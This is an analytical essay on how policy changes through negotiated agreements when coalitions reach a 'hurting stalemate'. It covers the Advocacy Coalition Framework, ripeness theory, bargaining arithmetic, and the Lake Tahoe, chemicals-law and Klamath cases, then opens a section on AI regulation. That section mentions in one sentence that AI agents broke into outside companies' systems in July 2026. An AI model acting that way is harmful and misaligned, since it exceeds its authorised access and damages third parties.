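Policy disputes also differ from wars in that a law is usually in force, and it usually suits one side better. In a 2023 article that he summarises in Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, Heinmiller argues that a coalition defending current policy can block major change as long as it controls a veto player, a person or body whose consent the change requires. Such a coalition does not need to bargain unless current policy, or the fight over it, has begun to harm its own members.

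This could happen in the Californian water dispute if judges kept stopping the pumps at short notice to protect the salmon. The stalemate would then hurt both coalitions. The supply coalition might still have enough votes in the legislature to block any new law, but farmers would not know in January whether they would have water in May. The river coalition would be winning court orders, but the salmon would keep declining because no law guaranteed them water between lawsuits.

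### Nine conditions for an agreement

Sabatier and Weible list nine prescriptions for negotiating and implementing agreements. Five of them, on composition, leadership, funding, duration and empirical content, largely match the advice on professional forums, but participants in a negotiation have to commit their organisations to an agreement as well as listen to each other.

1. **A hurting stalemate.** People who are satisfied with the status quo have little reason to give anything up, so negotiating with them is probably a waste of time.
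2. **Broad composition.** Even the difficult groups should take part, since they could otherwise undo the agreement.
3. **Neutral leadership.** Each side doubts that its opponents will negotiate fairly, so the talks need a mediator whom both respect, or a facilitator who is skilled at running meetings.
4. **A consensus rule.** Every participant has a veto. Sabatier and Weible give the same reason as for broad composition, since a group that loses a vote can wreck the agreement as easily as one that never attended.
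5. **Shared funding.** Money from several coalitions prevents the process from belonging to one of them.
6. **Duration and commitment.** Negotiators need at least as many meetings as a forum does, because they have to find terms that benefit both sides as well as sort out technical questions.
7. **Empirical content.** A substantial part of the dispute must concern facts that researchers can at least partly settle.
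8. **Trust.** The talks begin with massive distrust. Before they can agree, participants must come to believe that their opponents will listen, look for acceptable compromises and keep promises.
9. **Few alternative venues.** People negotiate seriously when they cannot expect to do much better in a court, a legislature or another agency.

The last condition comes from the mediation literature, where a party's best alternative means what it can expect to get if it does not sign. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a coalition that finds the status quo unbearable may still refuse to talk if it expects to win next year's election.

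Some of the nine conditions are in tension. Under the consensus rule, each group added to broaden the composition gets a veto. If each group independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given draft, four groups would all accept it about 66% of the time, and ten groups only about 35% of the time. Leaving out six of the ten groups would make agreement easier, but any of those six might then challenge the agreement in court.

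The American political system both encourages and hinders settlement. A major reform has to pass through so many institutions that it needs more than a bare majority, which makes deadlock likely and gives each coalition a reason to compromise. But the same institutions give a dissatisfied group other venues in which to pursue its goals. Britain and New Zealand have fewer such venues, and a party that wins a parliamentary majority can often impose its policy. Sabatier and Weible say their argument for inclusion holds "at least in the U.S.", and it is weaker where an excluded group has no court or second chamber to turn to.

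Zartman developed his theory for two-sided conflicts, and critics including O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, point out that it is harder to apply when there are more parties. Gunter (2011), in *The Combined Ripeness Model*, gives the example of the war in Afghanistan, where the United States, NATO and the Afghan government fought on the same side but had different policies. He asks whether one of them had to feel the stalemate or all three. Stephen Stedman concluded from the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe that some parties must feel it, but not all. In a policy negotiation with a consensus rule, however, everyone with a veto has to prefer the agreement to the alternative, so one coalition member that is able to wait may be enough to prevent a settlement.

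### A bargain in numbers

Whether a deal is possible depends on each side's best alternative to it. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, the supply coalition (A) and the river coalition (B) each score outcomes from 0 for complete defeat to 100 for complete victory.

Suppose two sides negotiate a deal worth 50 points to A and 55 to B. If the talks fail, they will go to court, where each expects an even chance of winning 100 points. Legal costs would be 15 points for A and 10 for B, so going to court is worth 35 points to A (50 minus 15) and 40 to B (50 minus 10). Both sign because the deal is worth 15 points more to each than going to court. The deal is worth 105 points in total because it avoids the legal costs and includes something useful to both sides, such as storing winter floodwater for use in spring.

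Now suppose that, before they sign, a new federal agency offers to hear complaints about water deliveries. A thinks it has a 75% chance of winning there, at the same cost. The value of its best alternative rises to 75 minus 15, or 60. The deal is still worth 50 to A, so A walks away, even though the terms are the same and A thinks no worse of B.

The sides may be able to save the agreement by changing its terms. If they can transfer points one for one, as they could with money, A needs at least 60 of the 105 and B needs at least 40, so a deal that gives A 62 and B 43 would work. But they have less room for agreement, because A's share must now lie between 60 and 65, whereas before it could lie between 35 and 65.

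What happens next depends on whether B sees the new agency in the same way.

| Situation | A's best alternative | B's best alternative | Shares for A that both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect an even chance in court | 35 | 40 | 35 to 65 |
| A expects a 75% chance at the new agency, B still expects an even chance | 60 | 40 | 60 to 65 |
| Both expect A to have a 75% chance | 60 | 15 | 60 to 90 |
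| A expects a 75% chance, B expects a 60% chance | 60 | 50 | none |

If B agrees that A will probably win at the agency, B's alternative drops to 15 and a deal becomes easy to find again, though on much worse terms for B. If both sides are optimistic, their alternatives add up to 110 points, more than the 105 a deal can offer, so they will fight. At least one side must be overestimating its chances, since their estimates of winning add up to 135%.

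When both sides have the same expectations of a new venue, it mainly changes who gets more. Agreement becomes impossible when each side is optimistic about its own chances there, which fits Zartman's argument that a stalemate depends on perception. This also connects negotiation to learning. A professional forum that brought the two sides' forecasts closer together, for instance through a legal opinion from experts they both trust, could make a settlement possible without changing anyone's view of what rivers are for.

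Real policies are less divisible than points. Lawmakers may have only three or four workable packages to choose from, and none may fall within a narrow range such as 60 to 65.

### What a broker can do

A broker may be able to help two coalitions reach an agreement once both find the status quo unacceptable and see no venue except negotiation. Karin Ingold describes the broker's role in a 2011 article on Swiss climate policy, which the web page *Hurting Stalemate* quotes.

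Switzerland is a favourable place for brokers. Sabatier and Weible class it with Austria and the Netherlands as a country with very strong norms of consensus. In systems where a few large associations negotiate with the government, they expect moderates to have a reason to arrange deals across coalitions. They use a borrowed description of such coalitions as having solid cores and fuzzy edges, where several members try to mediate. A broker in a country with weaker norms of compromise would find fewer such people to work with.

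Much of a broker's work is finding out what each side really expects. Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate their alternatives, because a side that can credibly claim an alternative of 60 will get better terms than one that admits to 35. Each side may tell a trusted third party what it would not tell the other. Zartman and de Soto, in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, advise mediators to assess whether a stalemate exists and how the parties see their position, and then encourage a ripe moment.

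Mediators can be blunt when they encourage a side to settle. In the autumn of 1995 Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator in the Bosnian war, told President Izetbegović that his side had probably conquered as much territory as it ever would, and that continuing the war would be a gamble with the nation's future. Holbrooke thought Izetbegović was overestimating his alternative to a settlement and was trying to lower that estimate.

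Third parties can also change the alternatives. Zartman thinks it took a Croatian offensive and NATO bombing to create the stalemate in Bosnia. A policy broker has gentler means, but one with legal authority might announce that she will write the rules herself if the talks fail by June. If this reduced the alternatives in the example from 35 and 40 to 25 and 30, the range of acceptable deals would widen from 30 points to 50. The threat works only if both coalitions expect to dislike her rules, because if one expects to like them, its alternative improves and it will wait for the deadline.

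### Negotiating without a stalemate

Governments can also create permanent forums where rivals can negotiate, without waiting for them to become desperate. *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Understand Collaborative Policy Processes* (Koebele, 2016) studies one example. In 2005, in response to past drought and expected shortages, the Colorado legislature created nine roundtables, one for each of the state's eight major river basins and one for the Denver area. Farmers, cities, local governments, industry and environmental groups all had seats. In 2013 the governor ordered the state's first water plan, and the roundtables had to draft proposals for it. Koebele interviewed 28 participants during the drafting.

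The rivals mostly cooperated on projects that served several purposes. Environmental members pointed out that healthy rivers brought in money from recreation. Farmers downstream supported projects to protect water quality because their fruit and vineyards needed it. As one participant put it, "people don't change their core values", but they had come to understand each other better and had found common interests. Some groups also united against a common opponent, such as outsiders who wanted to export water from their valley.

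State grants gave the members a reason to keep meeting. Each roundtable had money to spend on projects its members agreed on, and one participant was sure that this had saved the process. The arrangement departs from Sabatier and Weible's advice that funding should come from different coalitions. It probably worked because no single coalition could decide how to spend the money.

From these interviews and earlier research, Koebele proposes that people in a collaborative process will coordinate more with those they trust, those whose resources they need or those who share an enemy with them than with those who share their policy core beliefs. This reverses the framework's usual expectation about coalitions. It remains a hypothesis because she drew it partly from a single case and did her interviews before the roundtables had produced their plans. *Integrating collaborative governance theory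 with the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Koebele, 2018), a later journal article, offers three propositions and illustrates them with the Colorado interviews.

The roundtables also lacked the power to carry out what they agreed, which parties to a peace treaty normally have. One member called the process "an exercise in futility" because the group had no legal authority, but others thought that control over the grants gave them real power to change how their basins managed water. Koebele cites research by Tomas Koontz and Jens Newig, who found that implementing agreements of this kind required dedicated funding and leaders with good connections to other institutions.

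### The charge of circularity

Many scholars doubt that the idea of a "hurting stalemate" explains anything. If two enemies sign a treaty, a historian can always find evidence that both were tired of fighting, and if they do not, the historian can say that the moment was not ripe. In *Evaluating "Ripeness" and "Hurting Stalemate" in Mediated International Conflicts*, Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003) agree that scholars have typically used ripeness as a tautology, and quote Jeffrey Rubin's remark that a ripe moment exists by definition when efforts to calm a conflict succeed.

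Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, compared Zartman's, Richard Haass's and Stedman's versions of the theory and asked whether it was useful. According to Zartman, she considered it tautological and suggested studying the parties' willingness to settle instead. He replied that willingness keeps the element of perception but does not explain why people become willing. He also denied that the theory was tautological, because researchers can look for evidence of a stalemate and of a perceived way out without knowing whether negotiations followed, and a ripe moment can pass without anyone using it.

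This defence works in principle, but Zartman also admits that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come, or when people will stop trying to break out of a stalemate and start looking for an exit. O'Kane, who examined the theory against the Northern Ireland peace process, concludes that it depends too much on subjective information to support claims of prediction.

Gunter responds to such failures by combining several theories of ripeness into one model. He tests it on the Philippines and Northern Ireland because analysts had predicted a ripe moment in one conflict that did not come, while in the other a ripe moment came against their predictions. His model accounts for both outcomes. But he built it after the events and gave it many more factors, and a model with enough factors can explain almost any known outcome, so its success is not strong evidence.

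The psychologist Dean Pruitt, who studies conflict, made a more useful change in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005), replacing ripeness, a condition that the parties share, with readiness, a psychological state that each party has to some degree. Readiness depends on how strongly a party wants to end the conflict and how optimistic it is that negotiation will succeed. A researcher can therefore ask each side about both before talks begin and compare the answers over time. The theory can also account for cases in which one side is desperate and the other only mildly interested, where a yes-or-no test for a mutual stalemate gives no clear answer.

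Schrodt and colleagues tried to use the parties' actions to measure the stalemates that precede negotiations. They used a computer program to classify news agency reports on four conflicts (Israel and Lebanon, Israel and the Palestinians, the former Yugoslavia, and the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone), which gave them monthly counts of hostile and cooperative events over 154 to 284 months. They found that the long-term change in the amount of conflict was a better measure of a hurting stalemate than the level of conflict. This measure was associated with the start of negotiations and declined significantly afterwards. In the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, negotiations started and took effect after much longer delays.

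Their study shows that a stalemate can be measured without first looking at the outcome, which answers the strongest version of the circularity charge. It is weaker evidence that the theory is true. The researchers tried several ways of measuring ripeness, which increases the chance that one would fit, and they warn that changes in media coverage may have distorted some results. They also counted events instead of measuring beliefs, which are the subject of Zartman's theory.

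Policy researchers could apply the same remedy with better information, because coalitions leave more records than armies do and their members are easier to interview. Before talks begin, a researcher could estimate what each side spends on lawsuits and lobbying, how delays hurt it, how often its proposals have failed, and which courts, agencies or elections might still give it a better result. Confidential interviews could show how each side rates its chances. The researcher would then predict whether a deal is possible and wait to see the outcome.

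Such a study would test the theory only if it included disputes that never ended in agreement. If coalitions with high costs and poor alternatives settled no more often than others, that would count against the theory. Researchers using the framework have rarely recorded hurting stalemates in this way, so the evidence for the negotiation route is less clear than the theory.

### A new policy core or a split difference?

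Many settlements leave a programme's policy core unchanged. If the supply coalition wants to pump for 20 hours a day, the river coalition wants 10, and they agree on 15, the programme's purpose is still to supply as much water as the rules allow.

Sabatier and Weible describe a similar possibility at Lake Tahoe, where people who disagree about whether to develop or preserve the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes.

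The coalitions might instead agree to guarantee the rivers a minimum flow every year and to guarantee farms delivery of whatever is left, with compensation in dry years. This is a major change because the programme now has a second purpose. Yet the supply coalition may still believe that rivers exist to supply people, and it may have signed only because it preferred certainty to another ten years in court. A programme's policy core can therefore change without anyone's policy core beliefs changing, which is why negotiation is a separate route from learning.

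The consensus rule makes this kind of agreement harder to reach, because any group whose policy core is threatened can refuse. Participants may settle for terms that offend nobody, and Koebele lists such lowest-common-denominator solutions among the persistent problems of collaborative governance. One way to avoid them is to negotiate several issues at once, so that a coalition may accept a serious loss on one issue it cares about if it gains enough on another it cares about more.

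According to Gunter, Haass recommends the opposite tactic for international conflicts. He would break a dispute into smaller parts and settle each when it is ripe, as Israel and Jordan did when they made peace without resolving the rest of the Middle East conflict. In a policy dispute this would produce more agreements, but most would probably concern secondary matters. These could still add up to a different policy over a decade. Koebele notes that the framework defines major change as a clear departure from earlier policy in a single programme, which does not easily fit agreements that are reached in small steps or cover several agencies.

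Rival coalitions may not both move towards the middle. According to Koebele, Weible and Sabatier found in 2009 that the beliefs of rival coalitions in a collaborative subsystem had moved closer together, but mainly because one coalition had changed its views more than the other.

If the parties settle without changing their beliefs, the agreement still depends on their alternatives. In the numerical example, A walked away because the new agency opened before the signing. If it had opened a year later, A would have had the same reason to abandon the deal. A law that is hard to repeal, or a penalty for leaving, would reduce the temptation to do so. Without either, an agreement that changes the policy core may be less secure than one that only adjusts the pumping hours, because the side that gave up more has more to gain by reopening it.

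## How often has major policy change come without a shock?

Researchers have recorded many policy changes without a shock, but they have classified few of them as major. The largest count comes from *Policy Change* (Pierce, Peterson and Hicks, 2017), a review of 67 journal articles, published between 2007 and 2014, that used the framework to explain policy change. The articles cover 148 attempts to change a policy, of which 131 succeeded and 17 failed. The counts in this table come from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a detailed set of study notes on the review.

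| Route recorded | Among 131 changes | As the only route to a change | Among 17 cases of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External event | 78 (60%) | 20 | 10 (59%) |
| Policy-oriented learning | 73 (56%) | 16 | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 | 2 (12%) |
| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 (15%) | 2 | 0 |
| Internal event | 13 (10%) | 1 | 1 (6%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 71 of the changes had several routes. Another 52 had one route and eight had none.

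Of the 131 changes, 53 had no recorded external event. Eight of these had no route, two came only from a higher jurisdiction, and four or five involved an internal event (the two figures in the notes for the overlap between internal and external events differ slightly). The original researchers explained the remaining 38 or 39 changes, about 30% of the total, by learning or negotiation rather than by any event.

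Most of these may have been minor. The researchers classified only 28 of the 131 changes as major and 20 as minor, and left the other 83 unclassified. External events played a part in 18 of the 28 major changes but not in the other ten. At most five changes in the whole collection had an internal event without an external one, so at least five of those ten had no recorded event of either kind. Five to ten such changes out of 28 are enough to refute the strict hypothesis of 1999, if the original researchers described their cases correctly.

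Pierce and his co-authors also saw some support for the older view that external events accompany major change and learning accompanies minor change, but this support is weak. External events appear in 64% of the major changes and 58% of all the others. Learning appears in 60% of the minor changes and 55% of the rest. With such small groups, differences of five or six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

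### What the counts leave out

Researchers usually study policies that changed. Only 17 of the 148 processes ended without change, although most attempts to change a policy fail. External events were as common in those 17 processes as in the ones that ended in change, which gives no sign that an event makes change more likely. This doesn't show that events have no effect, because 17 cases are too few and they aren't a random sample.

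Two later studies, which Weible compares in *Policy Dynamics*, show how much the findings depend on whether researchers start with policy changes or with events. Li and Weible started with 72 policy changes in China and traced over 90% of them to events such as crises, economic changes or swings in public opinion. Nohrstedt and colleagues started with more than 10,000 natural disasters in 85 countries over 11 years and found no relationship between the disasters and policy change.

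The two results are compatible. If nine years in ten contain something a researcher could call a significant event, about 90% of policy changes will follow such an event even if events have no influence. The studies also counted different things, since the first included economic booms as events and the second included only natural hazards. Neither result shows how likely a government is to act after a particular crisis.

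The same bias affects the counts for learning and negotiation. Negotiation appears in 31% of the changes and 12% of the failures, but the 12% is based on only two cases. Researchers seldom write journal articles about talks that collapse after a few meetings. An accurate success rate would require a list of negotiations compiled before their outcomes were known.

Only 12 of the 41 negotiated changes had a recorded hurting stalemate, and 12 had a recorded policy broker. Under the theory, nearly every case should have had a stalemate. Either coalitions often settle without one or the original researchers did not look for it. The notes do not show which is true, but according to them researchers seldom state whether such features were present or absent. None of the 17 failures had a recorded stalemate either, even though long deadlock is a common reason for a policy to stay the same. This gives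 some support to the charge of circularity.

The coding was moderately reliable. In *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a conference paper on the same 67 articles, Pierce reports that coders agreed on at least 80% of the judgements for every item. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement people would reach by chance, was above 0.4. If two coders agree 80% of the time but would have agreed two-thirds of the time by guessing, their kappa is 0.4. These figures measure whether coders understood an article in the same way, but the coders may both have repeated a mistake in the article, such as overlooking a recession.

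Most of the articles also include little detail about the order of events. An election counts as an external event whether it took place five years before a negotiation or brought the negotiators to the table. Of the 41 negotiated changes, 18 also involved an external event, but the counts do not show how often that event mattered.

Later studies examine single subsystems in more detail. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, examined 76 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy from 2007 to 2021. Besides the framework's four routes, they found that changes also came from earlier decisions, attempts to reduce conflict, and technical learning. Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding a Period of Policy Change*, attribute the state's rule requiring companies to disclose the chemicals they use in hydraulic fracturing to policy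 entrepreneurs, timing, learning and a negotiated agreement. Industry and environmental groups had moved closer on disclosure while still disagreeing about fracturing itself. Weible describes Colorado's changes as minor and New York's ban on fracturing as major, so the disclosure rule is an example of agreement on a secondary matter, which is easier to reach.

Researchers have to judge case by case whether a major change happened without a shock. The Lake Tahoe settlement, the 2016 reform of American chemicals law and the 2010 Klamath Basin agreements are good candidates, because in each case long-standing opponents signed or supported the same text.

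### Lake Tahoe

By the early 1980s, Californians and Nevadans had been fighting over development around Lake Tahoe for nearly two decades. Casinos, motels and subdivisions had brought traffic, smog and polluted runoff, which fed algae and made the clear water cloudier. A compact between the two states, ratified by Congress, put land use under the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency. According to a court decision published by Earthjustice, the compact required the agency to adopt a plan that would meet environmental standards while allowing orderly growth.

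The agency adopted a plan in 1984. California's attorney general, John Van de Kamp, and an environmental group, the League to Save Lake Tahoe, sued, arguing that the plan did not protect the lake, and a federal judge blocked most new building. Nevada joined the case on the agency's side. In March 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* reported that the attorney general and the agency had agreed on 2,275 new houses over six years, subject to approval by the agency's board. This early attempt to settle failed, and the dispute "degenerated into bitter stalemate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peace for Tahoe*.

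The deadlock was hurting both sides. The injunction affected about 17,000 residential lots, and the tourist trade was already weak. In the Los Angeles Times article *Preliminary Tahoe Accord Could See End to Long Battle*, a representative of the local chamber of commerce said that the north shore had lost three banks and that business at some shopping centres had fallen by as much as 68%. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1986) described the developers as negotiating with "a gun at their heads".

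The environmental side had won in court but could still lose what it had gained. The Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, a group of lot owners and developers, was lobbying Nevada to leave the compact, and in 1985 the state's legislature came within one vote of doing so. A lawyer for California said that withdrawal would make the lawsuit moot and end the building ban.

In July 1985 a federal appeals court extended the injunction indefinitely. In the same week, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported, the agency's board agreed to a three-month trial of workshops. Its new executive director, William Morgan, had proposed them. Morgan had worked for the Forest Service at Tahoe, and Lake Tahoe News' *Remembering Bill Morgan's contributions* (2018) calls him an "honest broker" whom everyone trusted. He kept board members informed throughout so that they would accept the result. A professional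 facilitator, Geoffry Ball, ran the meetings, writing each argument on butcher paper and starring each concession.

About two dozen groups took part, including the Preservation Council, which was not a party to the lawsuit. They agreed beforehand that nobody would be bound unless everyone accepted the whole package and an economic study showed it would not be too harsh. After seven months they had tentative policies. The judge then allowed 300 houses and three commercial projects to go ahead, which gave builders an early benefit from the talks. The agency's board approved the final agreement by 12 votes to 1 in June 1987, and the four parties to the suit signed it in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Over Tahoe Basin Development Settled; Limited Building Permitted* (1987).

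The agreement appears to have compromised on the number of houses, allowing about 300 a year, compared with 340 under the tentative policies and about 380 under the failed settlement of 1985. The larger change was in which land people could build on. Officials would assess each of the 17,000 lots for environmental damage, and most owners would not be allowed to build. Governments planned to buy them out. California's voters had approved money for this in 1982. Nevada's voters rejected a $20 million bond issue in 1984 but approved a $31 million one in 1986. The agreement also limited new hotel rooms and commercial space and kept the ban on new casinos.

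Sabatier and Weible count this as major change, which is reasonable. The agency had not previously governed the basin by the compact's goal, and a rule that stops most owners of vacant lots from building is more than an adjustment. Because the compact had already set the goal, however, one can object that the 1987 plan only carried out a policy core adopted earlier. The negotiators did work from a legal standard that they had not had to negotiate.

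No disaster preceded the settlement, since the lake was losing its clarity gradually. A strict coder could still count the slump in tourism as an external event, and the court's rejection of the 1984 plan as either a policy failure inside the subsystem or an intervention by a higher authority. The slump made delay more expensive, but without the injunction the developers could have waited for the tourists to return. The environmental coalition had obtained the injunction itself by suing under an existing law.

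Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, compared questionnaires from people involved in Tahoe water policy in 1984 and 2001. Rival coalitions had moved closer on some beliefs about water quality and policy proposals, but people were no more likely to base their views on science in the cooperative period than in the period of conflict. The second survey came 14 years after the settlement, so the comparison cannot show that learning produced the agreement. Beliefs may have changed after the agreement, as preservationists' beliefs did in the Northwest Forest Plan. They may also have shifted because different people had entered the dispute, a warning from the researchers quoted in Environmental Leadership's 2011 blog post, *Coalitions, Science and Belief Change*.

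The settlement lasted, but the two sides kept disagreeing. In the Los Angeles Times article *Lake Stays Blue but Critics of Panel See Red* (2002), the League's director still described the agency as "essentially very pro-development", while business groups pressed in the other direction. Environmentalists later sued over a revised plan that concentrated development in existing towns, and Legal Planet's *Tahoe Regional Planning Agency Wins Big in Ninth Circuit* (2016) reports that an appeals court unanimously rejected their challenge. Nearly 30 years after the settlement, the two sides were arguing over revisions to a regional plan that both had once wanted to defeat or escape.

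### The chemicals law of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the federal Environmental Protection Agency power over industrial chemicals but made that power hard to use. The agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent about ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 an appeals court struck down most of it. In the law's first four decades the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

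For a long time this suited the chemical industry. Health and environmental groups could not get a stronger bill through Congress, although Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, introduced one repeatedly from 2005. They had more success outside Congress. California, Washington, Maine, Vermont and other states adopted their own controls, large retailers began to refuse products containing certain substances, and the European Union passed a much stricter law in 2006. Companies that sold the same products everywhere faced a growing set of different rules, and the federal agency was too weak to reassure their customers. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, endorsed reform.

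Neither coalition therefore had a very good alternative to a negotiated agreement. The industry could block a federal bill but could not stop fifty state legislatures. Health groups could keep winning state by state, but a state law usually covered only a few substances, and many states had no such laws. The fairly obvious trade was a stronger federal law in return for preemption, which means that federal law overrides state rules on the same matter. A similar trade is on offer in American AI policy.

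In May 2013 Lautenberg agreed on a bill with David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, where the chemical industry is a major employer. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Tom Udall, a Democrat from New Mexico, took over the negotiations. These senators were closer to moderates at the edges of a coalition than to a neutral mediator like Morgan. The Environmental Defense Fund supported the compromise, while the Environmental Working Group and several state attorneys general thought it gave away too much state power. Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator from California, fought the preemption terms for years and accepted the bill after negotiators narrowed them.

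President Obama signed the law in June 2016, after the House passed it 403 to 12. The agency must now review existing chemicals on a schedule and judge their risks without regard to cost, though it may consider cost when choosing a remedy. It must also make a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale. In return, a state generally cannot impose a new restriction on a chemical while the agency is evaluating it as a high priority, and the agency's final decision overrides state rules on the same risks. The law preserved state restrictions in place by April 2016 and action under older state laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about certain chemicals.

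This was a major change because the programme's purpose moved from intervening in exceptional cases to examining chemicals routinely. Implementation has been slow. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still used in the United States, until 2024.

The most dramatic event of the period came in January 2014, when a chemical used to clean coal leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia and left about 300,000 people without safe tap water. Little safety data existed on the chemical, which illustrated the reformers' complaint. The spill may have helped to keep the subject alive, but it cannot explain why the two sides were negotiating, because it came eight months after the Lautenberg–Vitter bill and five years after the industry had endorsed reform. The European law and the Republican victory in the 2014 Senate elections are external events under the framework. The European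 law plausibly mattered, since it changed what the large companies had to do regardless of American law.

### The Klamath Basin agreements of 2010

The Klamath River flows from southern Oregon to the Pacific in northern California. Farmers in the upper basin irrigate from it, several Native American tribes hold fishing or water rights, and four hydroelectric dams blocked salmon from hundreds of miles of river. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which delivers the irrigation water, had promised more than the basin could supply in a dry year.

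During the 2001 drought, the bureau shut off most of the water to more than a thousand farms to protect endangered fish. Protesters forced open the canal gates. The next year farmers received their water, and in September more than 30,000 salmon died in the lower river, where the flow was low and the water warm. In 2006 weak Klamath runs led federal regulators to close most commercial salmon fishing on a long stretch of the coast.

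Each side had now suffered badly under a decision that favoured the other, and neither could count on winning the next one. PacifiCorp, the power company that owned the dams, had a licence that expired in 2006, and federal agencies required fish ladders as a condition of a new one. The ladders would probably have cost its customers more than removing the dams.

Farmers, tribes, fishing groups, conservationists and government agencies negotiated for about five years with a facilitator, Ed Sheets. In February 2010 they signed two linked agreements. Under the first, farmers would accept a limit on their water in return for more predictable deliveries, tribes would not enforce some of their senior water rights against the farmers, and the federal government would spend about $1 billion restoring the rivers. Under the second, PacifiCorp would give up the four dams, and its customers would pay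 at most $200 million towards removing them.

The group that signed was broad but incomplete. The Hoopa Valley Tribe refused to sign because it thought the deal endangered its fishing rights. Two Oregon conservation groups, Oregon Wild and WaterWatch, opposed the deal as too generous to the farmers. In Siskiyou County, which contained three of the dams, nearly four in five voters rejected removal in a November 2010 advisory vote.

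Congress had to authorise and fund both agreements. Republicans won the House in that month's elections, and many of them wanted to cut spending and objected to tearing down working dams. Supporters introduced bills in several sessions, but none passed, and the water agreement expired at the end of 2015.

In 2016 the two states, the federal government and PacifiCorp amended the other agreement so that the dams could be removed through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses them, without an act of Congress. The commission approved the plan in 2022, and contractors had removed all four dams by the autumn of 2024. Removing them was a major change in how governments treat the river. The old policy on dividing the water stayed in force, however, and in the drought of 2021 the bureau again closed the main canal to the farmers.

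The Klamath is the weakest of these examples of change without a shock. The drought was an external event, the dead salmon were an internal one, and the talks began within a few years of both. PacifiCorp is a partial exception, because the expiry date of its licence had been known for 50 years.

### What the cases have in common

In all of these cases, the coalition that disliked the status quo used existing laws to make it painful for the other side. It used the compact at Tahoe, endangered species protections and dam licensing rules on the Klamath, and the states' power to legislate in the chemicals dispute. A coalition can therefore create a hurting stalemate deliberately, over several years. But a coalition that cannot turn to a court, a licensing body or a friendly state has no obvious way to hurt an opponent who is content to wait.

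Every case also has an event in its history that a coder could record as external, so none strictly counts as change without a shock. But Tahoe and the chemicals law are good evidence that major policy change can happen without a disaster first.

The settlements offered the side that gave something up a benefit it could count on. Lot owners at Tahoe could sell to the government, and chemical companies got fewer conflicting rules. The Klamath farmers would have received predictable deliveries if Congress had acted. None of the settlements depended on opponents agreeing first on the value of a forest, a river or a chemical plant.

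The outcomes differed mainly according to who had to carry out the bargain. At Tahoe the planning agency organised the talks, and its director prepared the board to accept the result. The chemicals bargain was an act of Congress, so nobody else had to ratify it. The Klamath negotiators needed money and consent from a legislature that had not taken part in the talks, and only the part of their agreement that they moved to another venue succeeded.

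## Which AI rules were adopted before the incidents of July 2026, and what produced them?

By early July 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Later that month, the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Laws passed since then may be responses to those incidents, but the four earlier laws cannot be, so they are the best test so far of whether AI policy can change without an alarming incident first.

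### Europe extends its rules from uses to models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate what people use AI for. A company that sold software for screening job applicants would have strict duties, while the maker of a spam filter would have almost none. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points out that this left a gap, because a general-purpose model can serve thousands of applications and belongs to no single category of use. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules and was among those that raised the problem in a public consultation in August 2021.

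The Council, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, took up the point within months. Slovenia, which then chaired it, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Council adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, which *Council of EU* (2022) summarises. Under this position, some of the duties for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that became part of them, but the Commission would work out the details later. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and wanted the law itself to impose duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

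By the autumn of 2023 the three institutions were in trilogue, the closed talks in which they settle the final text of a law. The Commission had proposed two tiers of rules, with the stricter tier for the most powerful models. TIME described the Commission's role as that of an "honest broker". At a meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the other negotiators to drop the tiered approach, and the Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

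As an alternative, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper seen by Euractiv (2023). Developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, say the three countries did this to spare domestic AI companies. The French developer Mistral was one of the companies worried about the rules.

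Spain, which by then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise on 28 November in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A model would be classed as posing a systemic risk if its training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers, but could show compliance by following a code of practice. This combined the codes the three governments wanted with the legal duties the Parliament wanted. Twelve topics were still open, which left plenty of room for trades, and the Spanish officials also prepared concessions to the Parliament on the unrelated question of how the Commission would later fill in details of the law.

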